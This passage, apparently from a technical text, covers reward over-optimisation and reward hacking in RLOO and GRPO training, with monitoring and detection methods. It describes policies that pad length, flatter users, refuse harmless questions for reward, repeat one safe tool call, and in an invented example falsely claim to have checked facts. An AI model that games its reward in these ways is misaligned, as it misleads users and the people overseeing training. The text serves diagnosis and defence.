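$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and the initial policy has a reward of 0. The first term is the gain that optimisation would bring if it continued at the same rate, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero:

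$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at half the optimal divergence loses only about 5% of the gain. Continuing to a KL of 148 loses all of it. The peak's location is very sensitive to b. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak to a KL of about 7, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106. A curve fitted to the early part of a run is therefore an unreliable guide to when to stop. The formula also fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

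Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance. Selecting for a proxy score one point higher then raises the gold reward by 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 points on average, so the gold reward keeps rising, though by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed fall that the errors must have a different form or that another effect is involved. An exploit is one possible explanation, because its error is largest where the score is highest.

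Policies trained against larger reward models reached higher gold rewards. More data also helped with a reward model of 12 million parameters, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. In these experiments the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It didn't raise the gold reward at a given KL, though the researchers suspected this result depends on the training settings.

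The curve's general shape probably carries over to RLOO, but its constants do not. Razin and colleagues also saw the true reward fall late in some RLOO runs. However, best-of-n sampling followed a different formula, d(a − bd), and used far less KL than PPO for the same gain. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard different algorithms have optimised.

The same pattern has since appeared with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a medical test outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy kept rising and reached 72%. The decline was steeper on science questions, where the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

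### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model choosing a response as picking the best of N random draws. If the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest reward is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which grows very slowly with N.

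Two things limit N. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K samples. And M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p suits any given prompt. The gain over the initial policy therefore obeys

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Performance scales roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves this up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. Until K reaches log M, the policy hasn't used all the information in the data. Beyond that point, more divergence can't improve performance and may cause over-optimisation.

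They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. Over that range, √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times the data increases this term by only 40%.

The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward with clean labels, and about 95 to 96% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones. But for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost exactly as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

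In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N sampling and policy tilting, which gives more weight to high-scoring samples from the reference policy. Both methods choose among responses that the reference policy generated, and neither RLOO nor any other policy training was involved. RLOO changes the policy and then samples from the changed version, so it can reach responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples from the reference policy.

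Their proofs also assume a better-behaved proxy than most training runs have. It gives an average score to any response that the data provide no information about, so a policy can't gain by moving to unfamiliar responses. A trained reward model extrapolates instead, and may give such a response a very high score. The formula therefore describes the best result the data allow, and doesn't predict how much a policy worsens after it finds an exploit.

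### Reward models that write a verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better, sometimes after written reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared "Thinking" judges, which reason first, with "Answer-Only" judges. The study trained policies to write stories using online DPO, which samples two responses from the current policy and trains it on the judge's choice between them. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard.

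At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set more often than Answer-Only judges did, but they were usually worse as sources of reward. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge, though the difference exceeded sampling error in only five. Policies trained with Thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 rating points compared with 60 for Answer-Only judges.

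Within one training run, a Thinking judge saved when its test accuracy was 79.2% trained a better policy than a later version whose accuracy was 82.3%. Larger policies declined sooner under Thinking judges. The gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while those of the two smallest were still near their peaks around step 460. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they measured by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues measured by training steps, so the two results may not conflict.

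The ranking of the judges could be an artefact of the gold standard, which is an Answer-Only judge from the same model family. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is no better than chance. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the experiment can't show that reasoning is the cause. The experiment still adds to the evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show how a judge will behave once the policy starts to change.

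### Length, formatting, flattery and templates

Reward models learn whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected responses in their training data, including features unrelated to quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the resulting exploits. Its account of length, formatting and flattery is largely qualitative, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

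Length is the most common feature that policies exploit. Human judges find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, so the longer response wins more often than it should. During training, policies learn to pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases. The survey cites Singhal and colleagues, who attribute a large part of the measured gains from RLHF to length alone. Reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning have the same bias, and give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

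A reward model can turn a small bias in its data into a large one by extrapolating. Suppose that when two responses are equally good and one is twice as long, judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly gives 0.405 points for each doubling of length. If it applies the same rule everywhere, a 1,600-token response gets 1.2 points more than an equally good 200-token one, which corresponds to winning 77% of comparisons. The judges may never have compared responses of such different lengths. As long as the lengths within a group vary, the longer responses have an advantage, so responses keep growing until the KL penalty or the length limit stops them.

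Overuse of formatting and an authoritative tone develops in a similar way. If preferred answers in the data tend to have headings, lists or confident wording, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for these features themselves. The policy can add them to almost any answer, and they are easier to produce than a better argument.

Flattery develops when judges prefer responses that agree with them. The reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy then endorses the user's claims, whether right or wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish a shallow form, in which the policy inserts phrases of agreement, from a deeper one, in which it argues for the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it. They also cite tests on twelve models in which this tendency increased with capability, perhaps because more capable models infer the user's opinion more accurately.

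A fixed template is a phrase or structure that raises the score whatever the prompt. A reward model can learn to reward such a template when a phrase is common in preferred responses and rare in rejected ones, so that the phrase alone predicts the label. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy with an Answer-Only judge, each with 4 billion parameters, and found that 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge rated that checkpoint highly, so the shared line shows a severe loss of variety but not necessarily a fall in quality.

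### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on an exploitable reward

Only one of these studies compares algorithms directly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. These models read images as well as text, and their main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards came from rules and automatic checks, not from a reward model trained on preferences.

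They describe three types of hacking. In decision hacking, the policy refuses harmless questions because refusing increases its reward. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects in the image to get a bonus but doesn't use them to answer. In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template to every question. After training, a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, evaluated the responses and produced four measures.

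| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate | Share of the trained policy's responses that the judge classifies as hacking |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | The same share, among responses with a higher proxy reward than the starting policy's response |
| Reward-oracle gap | Average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Worse rate | Share of responses that the judge scores below the starting policy's |

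The simplest reward shows how decision hacking arises. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it cost 3, while answering a harmless one earned 1.5 and refusing it cost 1.5. If the policy thinks a question is risky with probability q, refusing pays better when

$$3q - 1.5(1-q) \;>\; -3q + 1.5(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \tfrac13$$

In the basic training set, 36% of the questions were risky. A policy that ignored both image and question would therefore get a higher reward by always refusing than by always answering. Trained on this reward with GRPO, the smallest model had a hacking rate of 42.6%, and its average quality score fell by 0.98 points. Its newly rewarded failure rate was even higher, so hacking was especially common where the proxy reward had improved. The largest model had a lower hacking rate, 18.3%, but the judge scored 54.9% of its responses below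 the starting policy's.

Evidence hacking appeared when the researchers added a reward for naming things in the image. A program checked only for matching words, and the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. In a second task, answering questions about charts, a vision model checked whether the response used the image, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliable the check was, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

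In the chart task, training with a reward for format alone increased the reward 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. The 4.7-fold figure should be interpreted carefully, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing what RLOO or GRPO learns. But rewards that checked the answer improved accuracy more than four times as much per point of reward, which also suggests that a format reward can rise with little gain in accuracy.

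The comparison of algorithms used a deliberately absurd reward. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, most other responses scored −1, and long responses lost more. Each run used groups of eight, a β of 0.04 and two passes over 500 training examples. GRPO's hacking rate was 48 to 53% across model sizes, and RLOO's was 67 to 68%. DAPO's was 67.2% with the smallest model and 45.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model. RLOO reached a high reward fastest, and at 8 billion parameters the judge scored 86.1% of its responses to harmless questions below the starting policy's.

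Yao and colleagues recommend avoiding RLOO when the reward is exploitable. They explain that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards because it divides by the standard deviation, which is consistent with the arithmetic. If the phrase scores 5 and seven ordinary answers of 65 words score −6, the phrase has an advantage of 11 in RLOO and 2.65 in GRPO. Both used the same β for the KL penalty, so in such a group the penalty was about four times as large relative to the reward in GRPO. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of a weaker effective penalty in RLOO.

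The result also reflects how fast each algorithm optimises the reward. Since the phrase is the best response under this reward, the fastest algorithm shows the most hacking after a fixed number of steps. The same speed would be a benefit with a correct reward. RLOO's larger advantages depend on the large gap between 5 and the ordinary scores. If an exploit scores only slightly more than an ordinary response, the order can reverse, because GRPO, unlike RLOO, enlarges small differences.

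### The slide generator that stopped making slides

An exploit can develop even when it earns little reward, as Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) show in *Learning to Present*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make slide presentations by calling 14 tools, such as web search and slide creation. The reward for each call was the change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus a penalty if it failed. One tool, review_deck, only reported the state of the presentation and always succeeded, even with no slides. They used GRPO with two responses per group and no KL penalty.

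| Training step of the saved model | Average training reward over the preceding 50 steps | Presentation quality | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.655 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| 300 | −0.375 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | about −0.1 | 0 | 0% |

At step 200 the model was useful, and its quality score was about a third higher than the untrained model's. By step 300 it made two productive calls and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000 it called review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides, earning 0.01 points per call for a total of 0.35. The training reward rose throughout. Its wide spread around step 300 came from leftover behaviour of the original model, though the researchers at first took it for healthy variety.

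Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the missing KL penalty and the group size of two. The penalties for failed calls seem to have mattered at least as much as the bonus. The average training reward rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1 and never became positive, so most of the improvement came from avoiding failed calls, and choosing a tool that can't fail is the safest way to do that even without a bonus.

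As in any group of two, GRPO assigned advantages of 1 and −1 whether the rewards differed by 0.01 or by 1. For a difference of 0.01, RLOO would have assigned 0.01 and −0.01. But when a group pairs review_deck with a failed call, which loses a full point, RLOO's advantages are 1.01 and −1.01, almost the same as GRPO's. RLOO would thus have weakened the incentive to collect the bonus but not the incentive to avoid failed calls, and without a KL penalty it might well have led to the same behavior.

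## Reading a training run and finding the fault

The proxy reward rises both in runs that work and in runs that end in reward hacking. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Other measurements can also change for several reasons, so diagnosing a fault requires combining them and then testing the explanations that fit.

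### What to log

Most of these measurements should come from a fixed set of several hundred prompts that the run doesn't train on. The prompts in the training batches change from step to step, and a Bradley-Terry score contains an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a batch's average score can change even if the policy doesn't. The tie rate and the gradient norm have to come from the training batches.

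| Quantity | How to compute it | Healthy course |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Mean reward model score, before subtracting the KL penalty | Rises, then levels off |
| Held-out quality | Share of prompts where a trusted judge prefers the new response to the starting policy's, counting a tie as half | Rises with the proxy reward, then levels off |
| KL divergence | Sum of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the tokens of a response, averaged over responses | Rises ever more slowly |
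| Within-group spread | Variance of the scores in each group, averaged over groups | Falls gradually |
| Tied groups | Share of groups with equal rewards, with high and low rewards counted separately | Low ties fall, high ties rise |
| Token entropy | Mean of −Σ p log p over next-token probabilities | Falls, then levels off |
| Diversity across responses | Number of different meanings or solutions among the good responses in 8 to 16 samples per prompt | Falls little |
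| Length | Median, 90th percentile, and share of responses that reach the limit | Settles early |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector, before any clipping | Steady or slowly falling, without spikes |

A library that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score may log only the difference, which can fall while the score rises. If the reward has several parts, each needs its own curve. Verma lists a failure in which the reward for correct format reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

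Held-out quality is the most informative measurement, but it is noisy. With 400 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 for the difference between two checkpoints if their errors are independent. The standard error rises to around 8 points on tests of about 36 questions, on which Verma's search agent once peaked at 66.7% and 41.7%. He now reports 44.0% on 500 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and treats the earlier peaks as a lesson about small samples. A judge's preference can also depend on the order of the two responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4 compare each pair in both orders.

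KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, but a harmful change may increase it only slightly. Wang and colleagues note that severe over-optimisation occurs even under strict KL limits, because a policy can adopt a feature such as a flattering tone with little divergence. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its responses with a flattering sentence, and training raises this to 100% without changing anything else. The divergence is log 20, or 3.0 for the whole response. Over 300 tokens, that is 0.01 per token, which is easy to overlook.

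The spread has to be measured within groups, as the variance among rewards for the same prompt. The standard deviation of a whole batch also includes differences between prompts, which the leave-one-out baseline removes, so it can be large even when RLOO has almost nothing to learn from. A large within-group spread can also be a bad sign, as it was in the run that stopped making slides. If an exploit scores 2 points more than ordinary responses and makes up a share p of the samples, it adds 4p(1 − p) to the variance. This is 0.04 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50% and 0.04 when p is 99%. A spread that rises in the middle of a run and then falls may mean that an exploit is taking over.

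Ties need to be counted before the software discards any groups, because filtering removes them all. With a learned reward model, one can count the groups whose reward spread is below a small fixed value.

Entropy also falls when the policy stops giving wrong answers. Verma calls low entropy productive as long as held-out results and the variance of the reward are still improving. The same per-token entropy allows more variety in a longer answer. At 0.05 per token, a 20-token answer has a total entropy of 1, equivalent to fewer than three equally likely answers. A 400-token answer has a total of 20, equivalent to hundreds of millions, though many may differ only in wording.

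Diversity within each prompt can stay high even when responses to all prompts follow the same template, so it helps to also log the share of responses, across prompts, that begin or end with the same words.

Longer responses may be better, or the reward model may simply favour length. The correlation between length and score within groups is a first check. The gradient norm in RLOO grows with the scale of the scores, so norms aren't comparable between runs whose scores have different scales. With AdamW, a falling norm doesn't guarantee small steps.

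### Why averages over single responses miss diversity collapse

An evaluation with one response per prompt can't measure how much a policy's responses to the same prompt vary. Suppose one policy gives varied responses to each test prompt, and a second always returns a single response sampled from the first. The evaluation could receive the same texts from both, and then accuracy, length, the judge's score and every other property of the texts would be identical.

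The average of any property f over single responses is Σ π(y)f(y), so the average doesn't change when probability moves from one response to another with the same f. The probability that two samples from the same prompt are identical is Σ π(y)², and estimating it requires comparing those samples with each other. Token entropy can reveal a loss of diversity because it uses the policy's probabilities, not just the texts.

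*Evaluation Blindness* cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold.

### When the evaluator shares the reward model's mistakes

An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward model can miss the exploits that the policy finds. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus 1 point for every extra 100 words, and the evaluator's is true quality plus 0.8 points. If training makes responses 200 words longer and lowers their true quality by 1 point, the reward model's score still rises by 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the evaluator's rises by 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 points.

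A larger evaluator doesn't solve this if its labels have the same bias. The experiments by Yao and colleagues have a related weakness, because their judge comes from the same model family as the policies. In the chart task, the judge was also the vision model that checked responses during training, so the model that measured the lower hacking rate there had also supplied part of the reward.

A few hundred pairs that people have labelled carefully can be used to test whether the reward model and the evaluator make the same mistakes. If the reward model is wrong on 30% of 200 pairs and the evaluator on 20%, both would be wrong on about 12 pairs if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 30, they may share a bias, or some pairs may be hard for any judge. Reading those 30 pairs helps to tell which. If the wrongly preferred response is usually the longer or more confident one, the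 evaluator is unsuitable for this run.

Human judges aren't necessarily independent of the reward model either, because the bias in the preference data often came from people's taste for long answers. Giving judges more time and a way to check facts makes their judgement more independent.

### Patterns and tests

Each row of this table gives a pattern, its likely cause, the main alternative and a test that separates them.

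| Pattern | Likely fault | Main alternative | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat proxy reward, low spread | The reward model can't tell the responses apart | The responses really are equally good | Ask the trusted judge to compare pairs from the same groups |
| Flat proxy reward, normal spread | Learning rate too low or β too high | Software error or noisy scores | Train on ten prompts with a higher learning rate and β = 0 |
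| Proxy reward up, held-out quality down | Reward hacking | Faulty evaluator | Remove the suspected feature from the responses and score them again |
| Training reward up, evaluation down, format errors only in evaluation | Training and evaluation use different prompt templates | Reward hacking | Compare the exact text that the model receives in each |
| Good single responses, falling variety | Diversity collapse | Bad responses have disappeared | Measure variety among good responses only |
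| Many ties at low reward | Prompts too hard | The checker rejects good answers | Score known good answers |
| Many ties at high reward | Solved prompts | Exploit | Have an independent evaluator judge the tied groups |
| Length up, quality flat | The reward model favours length | The loss favours long correct answers | Pad some responses with empty phrases and score them again |
| Sudden rise in KL and gradient norm | Steps too large | Sampling and training software disagree | Compare their log-probabilities for the same responses before any update |

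In the first row, if the judge clearly prefers some samples to others, the reward model is probably failing to reward differences that matter. If the judge finds no clear difference either, the policy may have reached its limit, or its samples may be too similar. One way to find out is to have the reward model and the judge score a stronger model's answers to the same prompts. If both rate those answers higher, better answers exist but the policy isn't sampling them. The remedy is then to change the prompts, the sampling or the starting policy, since a new reward model won't help much.

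Ties at low reward need a similar check. If known good answers pass, the next step is to sample a hundred or more responses to each of a few failing prompts. One or two successes on a prompt mean that the model could eventually learn from it with larger groups, while no successes suggest that the prompt is too hard for the model for now.

Some faults don't show up in these curves. *Evaluation Blindness* describes an error in TRL's implementation of GRPO, where one correction used an average over the response in place of each token's probability ratio. The loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3. This is a good reason to test an RLOO implementation on a case small enough to calculate by hand, such as a policy with three possible responses.

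Software for fast sampling can also break the on-policy assumption. In one of Verma's tests, a version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights generated the responses while the full version trained on them. For 18.6% of tokens, the ratio of their probabilities was below 0.8 or above 1.2, although the two versions were supposed to be the same policy.

### A practitioner's failure catalogue

Verma's book includes a numbered catalogue of failures, with the signs of each and the training steps at which it tends to appear. The entries most relevant to RLOO are these:

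| Failure | Signs | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Token entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, responses become identical, KL spikes | 20–50 |
| Advantage collapse | Reward spread falls to zero with average reward above zero, gradient norm crashes | 30–80 |
| Late collapse | About 80 stable steps, then a sudden collapse | 80–200 |
| Repetition hacking | Reward flat or rising, KL rising, judge's score falling, text turns to nonsense | 50–150 |
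| Length bias | Median length rises while correctness stays flat | 100–200 |
| Reference drift | Reward and KL keep rising while held-out quality falls | 100–300 |

Verma says that such warning signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, and he recommends choosing limits before the run starts. His defaults are a minimum entropy of 0.10, a maximum KL of about 0.5 and a gradient norm clipped at 1.0. He recommends acting if entropy stays below the minimum for about ten consecutive steps. He also recommends using tasks that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

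These figures all come from Verma's runs on one or a few GPUs, mostly with variants of GRPO and always with rewards that a program can verify. He describes the limits as starting points. The step numbers depend on the learning rate and batch size, so the order in which the signs appear is more likely to carry over to other runs than their timing.

Some entries need changes for RLOO. Verma attributes entropy collapse to clipping, which limits how much a good token's probability can rise. An RLOO run that takes one step per batch has probability ratios of 1 and never clips, so entropy collapse in that run would need another explanation. He attributes length bias to a loss that averages over tokens. The original form of RLOO treats the whole response as one decision, so a bias in the reward model is the more likely cause.

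The sign for advantage collapse is also incomplete. If every response fails and failure earns 0, the average reward is zero too, so counting the ties directly is safer. The KL limit is hard to apply because Verma's chapter on monitoring gives it as 0.5 without a unit. A limit of 0.5 per token allows a divergence of 100 in a 200-token response, far beyond the peak in the worked example of Gao and colleagues' formula. A limit of 0.5 for the whole response would stop most runs almost immediately.

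### Disagreement between reward models

When a policy exploits one reward model, a second reward model with different weaknesses should often give the exploit a lower score. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports the closest published test, which uses programs that check answers instead of reward models. It runs a buggy checker and a strict one on many generated responses, then records how often their decisions differ and how often the buggy checker accepts a response that the strict one rejects. The second rate matters more for hacking, because training reinforces only what the buggy checker accepts.

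For learned reward models, one could count the pairs of responses within a group that the training reward model and a second model order differently. This count will also rise if responses become nearly equal in quality, since small score gaps are easy to reverse. It is better to count only pairs where the training reward model scores one response much higher and the second model prefers the other.

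This detector's error rates with two learned reward models are unknown. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses the strict checker as the reference, and its error rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. A second reward model has its own errors. If both models learned from the same preference data, they may both give the same exploit a high score, leaving no disagreement to detect.

### Outliers inside the reward model

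A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before computing a score. Miao and colleagues look for responses whose representations differ from those of any response the starting policy produces. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns to compress this representation during training, keeping information about preferences and discarding the rest.

The detector first collects the representations of responses from the starting policy and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new response with representation s, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

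$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

which measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose the representation has two independent coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A response that lies 3 units away along the first coordinate has d² = 9/4 = 2.25, while one that lies 3 units away along the second has d² = 9/0.25 = 36. If the starting responses follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. The chance of a value at least this large is then 32% for the first response and about 1 in 66 million for the second. The detector flags responses for which this chance is below 1%, and the share of flagged responses measures how severe the hacking is.

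Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets, using PPO. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacking had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones, whereas Euclidean distance separated the two groups poorly. The main text shows these results in plots but doesn't report rates of missed cases or false alarms. GPT-4 checked for a fixed list of faults, including excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so its labels may miss other exploits.

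The detector requires training InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking. It also flags unusual responses, which could include a new and excellent kind of answer. The nominal 1% isn't a dependable false-alarm rate, because the researchers remove extreme starting responses before estimating the distribution, which makes ordinary responses look more unusual. Applying the detector to fresh responses from the starting policy would give a better baseline.

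*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examines the policy's internal activations instead. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier on features of the two copies' activations. The classifier can estimate whether a response is reward hacking while the model is still writing it. Because it learns from known examples, it may not recognise a new kind of exploit.

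### Audits of responses

The most direct method is to have people or a language model read responses and look for hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared six language models on this task. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hacking example higher than a random harmless one. AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The false-alarm rates differed much more. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of harmless examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 3.5% and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. *RH-Detect* also warns that pooling several sources can inflate a detector's AUROC, because the pooled score may reflect how well it separates easy hacking examples in one source from easy harmless ones in another.

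False alarms matter most when hacking is rare. If 10 of 1,000 responses are hacking, a rate of 2.2% produces about 22 false alarms and a rate of 35.3% about 349. The raw number of flags is then misleading, but one can correct it. If a share h of the responses are hacking, the expected share of flags is

$$f = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{f-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

where J is again the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A detector that catches 90% of hacking, raises 3.5% false alarms and flags 5% of responses implies that about 1.7% are hacking. The rates from a benchmark may not hold for another task, so it is worth running the detector on the starting policy's responses too and looking for an increase.

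Two detectors can agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks for AI agents and had a Claude model and a GPT model judge 1,258 runs. The judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, but this rate doesn't measure how often both were wrong. In one type of task, all 41 cases that both judges called hacking depended on evidence from the agent's sequence of actions, which the submitted code didn't directly show. An audit that reads only final answers would miss such cases.

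Audits during training, like tests before training, should start with the highest-scoring responses, but a random sample is still useful. In programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models sometimes tried to cheat and still failed the visible tests, so an audit limited to successful answers would have missed these attempts. *EvilGenie* also reported that language models were highly effective at detecting cheating. But people reviewed only the cases that some detector had flagged, so the study measured false alarms better than missed cheating.

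An auditor can also use information that was not used to compute the reward. *ContextRL* (2026) used a reward model with extra context to recheck about 230,000 responses from one pass through its training data. The model flagged 20,600 of them (8.9%) as having a correct final answer but mistakes in the reasoning. If every response the model accepted also had a correct answer, the flagged responses are about 15% of all responses with correct answers. Both percentages depend on the model's judgement.

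Yao and colleagues recommend comparing the overall hacking rate during training with their newly rewarded failure rate, which counts only responses that score higher than the starting policy's. This comparison becomes less sensitive late in a run, because once almost every response outscores the starting policy's, the two rates are nearly the same regardless of how much hacking there is.

Detection figures from outside language modelling are less useful here. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors for games and control tasks and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacking. But some of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which RLHF can't measure directly.

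### A constructed run

The following run and its figures are invented. RLOO trains a policy to answer practical questions, using a learned reward model and four responses per prompt. At each checkpoint, the policy generates eight responses to each of the same 400 prompts, and the judge evaluates one response per prompt.

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
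| Judge's win rate against the starting policy | 50% | 61% | 58% | 44% |
| KL divergence per response | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of scores within prompts | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Groups with a standard deviation below 0.2 | 2% | 3% | 1% | 23% |
| Token entropy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Different meanings among eight responses | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Median length in tokens | 210 | 212 | 219 | 230 |
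| Gradient norm relative to step 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

After step 200 the proxy reward keeps rising, but the win rate falls by 17 points. The drop is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Diversity collapse doesn't explain it either, because the number of different meanings among the samples has hardly changed.

Two hypotheses remain. The reward model may overrate something that the policy has learned to do, which would be reward hacking. Or the answers may really have improved, and the judge penalizes some harmless feature of them.

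The developers read the top-scored responses from step 400 and notice that many end with the same sentence, which claims that the writer has checked every fact against official sources. The policy can't look anything up, so the claim is false. But this doesn't yet show that the sentence raises the scores, because the responses that include it might also be better answers.

To test the two hypotheses, they delete the sentence from the step-600 responses, add it to the step-0 responses, and rescore both sets. If the reward model is rewarding better answers, deleting the sentence should barely change the proxy reward. If it is rewarding the sentence itself, deleting the sentence should remove most of the gain, and adding it to the step-0 responses should raise their scores.

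Deleting the sentence from the answers at step 600 lowers their proxy reward from 2.6 to 0.7, so the sentence accounts for about 73% of the gain in proxy reward. Adding it to the answers at step 0 raises their proxy reward from 0.0 to 2.0. The diagnosis is reward hacking. Deleting the sentence also raises the judge's win rate at step 600 from 44% to 58%, so the rest of the answer is still better than the starting policy's.

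The spread gave an earlier warning than the win rate. It rose from 0.75 at step 200 to 1.10 at step 400, when about 40% of responses had the sentence. Over the same steps the win rate fell by only 3 points, which is within the noise. An audit of the highest-scoring of the eight responses to each prompt could have found the exploit even earlier. At step 200 the sentence appeared in only 2% of all responses, but because it adds 2 points to the score, it would have appeared in roughly 13% of these top responses.

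Verma's limits would not have helped. Entropy never came near his limit of 0.10. At step 600 the KL divergence was about 0.05 per token, which is a tenth of his maximum if that maximum is per token. If it applies to the whole response, the run had already exceeded it by step 200, when the policy was still improving.

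## Repairing the reward and limiting optimisation

When a diagnosis points to reward hacking, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, raise the KL penalty, reshape the scores, combine several reward models, or collect new preferences and retrain. This order runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Most of these remedies work by changing the rewards in a group. If a remedy adds c_i to the reward of response i, that response's leave-one-out advantage changes by

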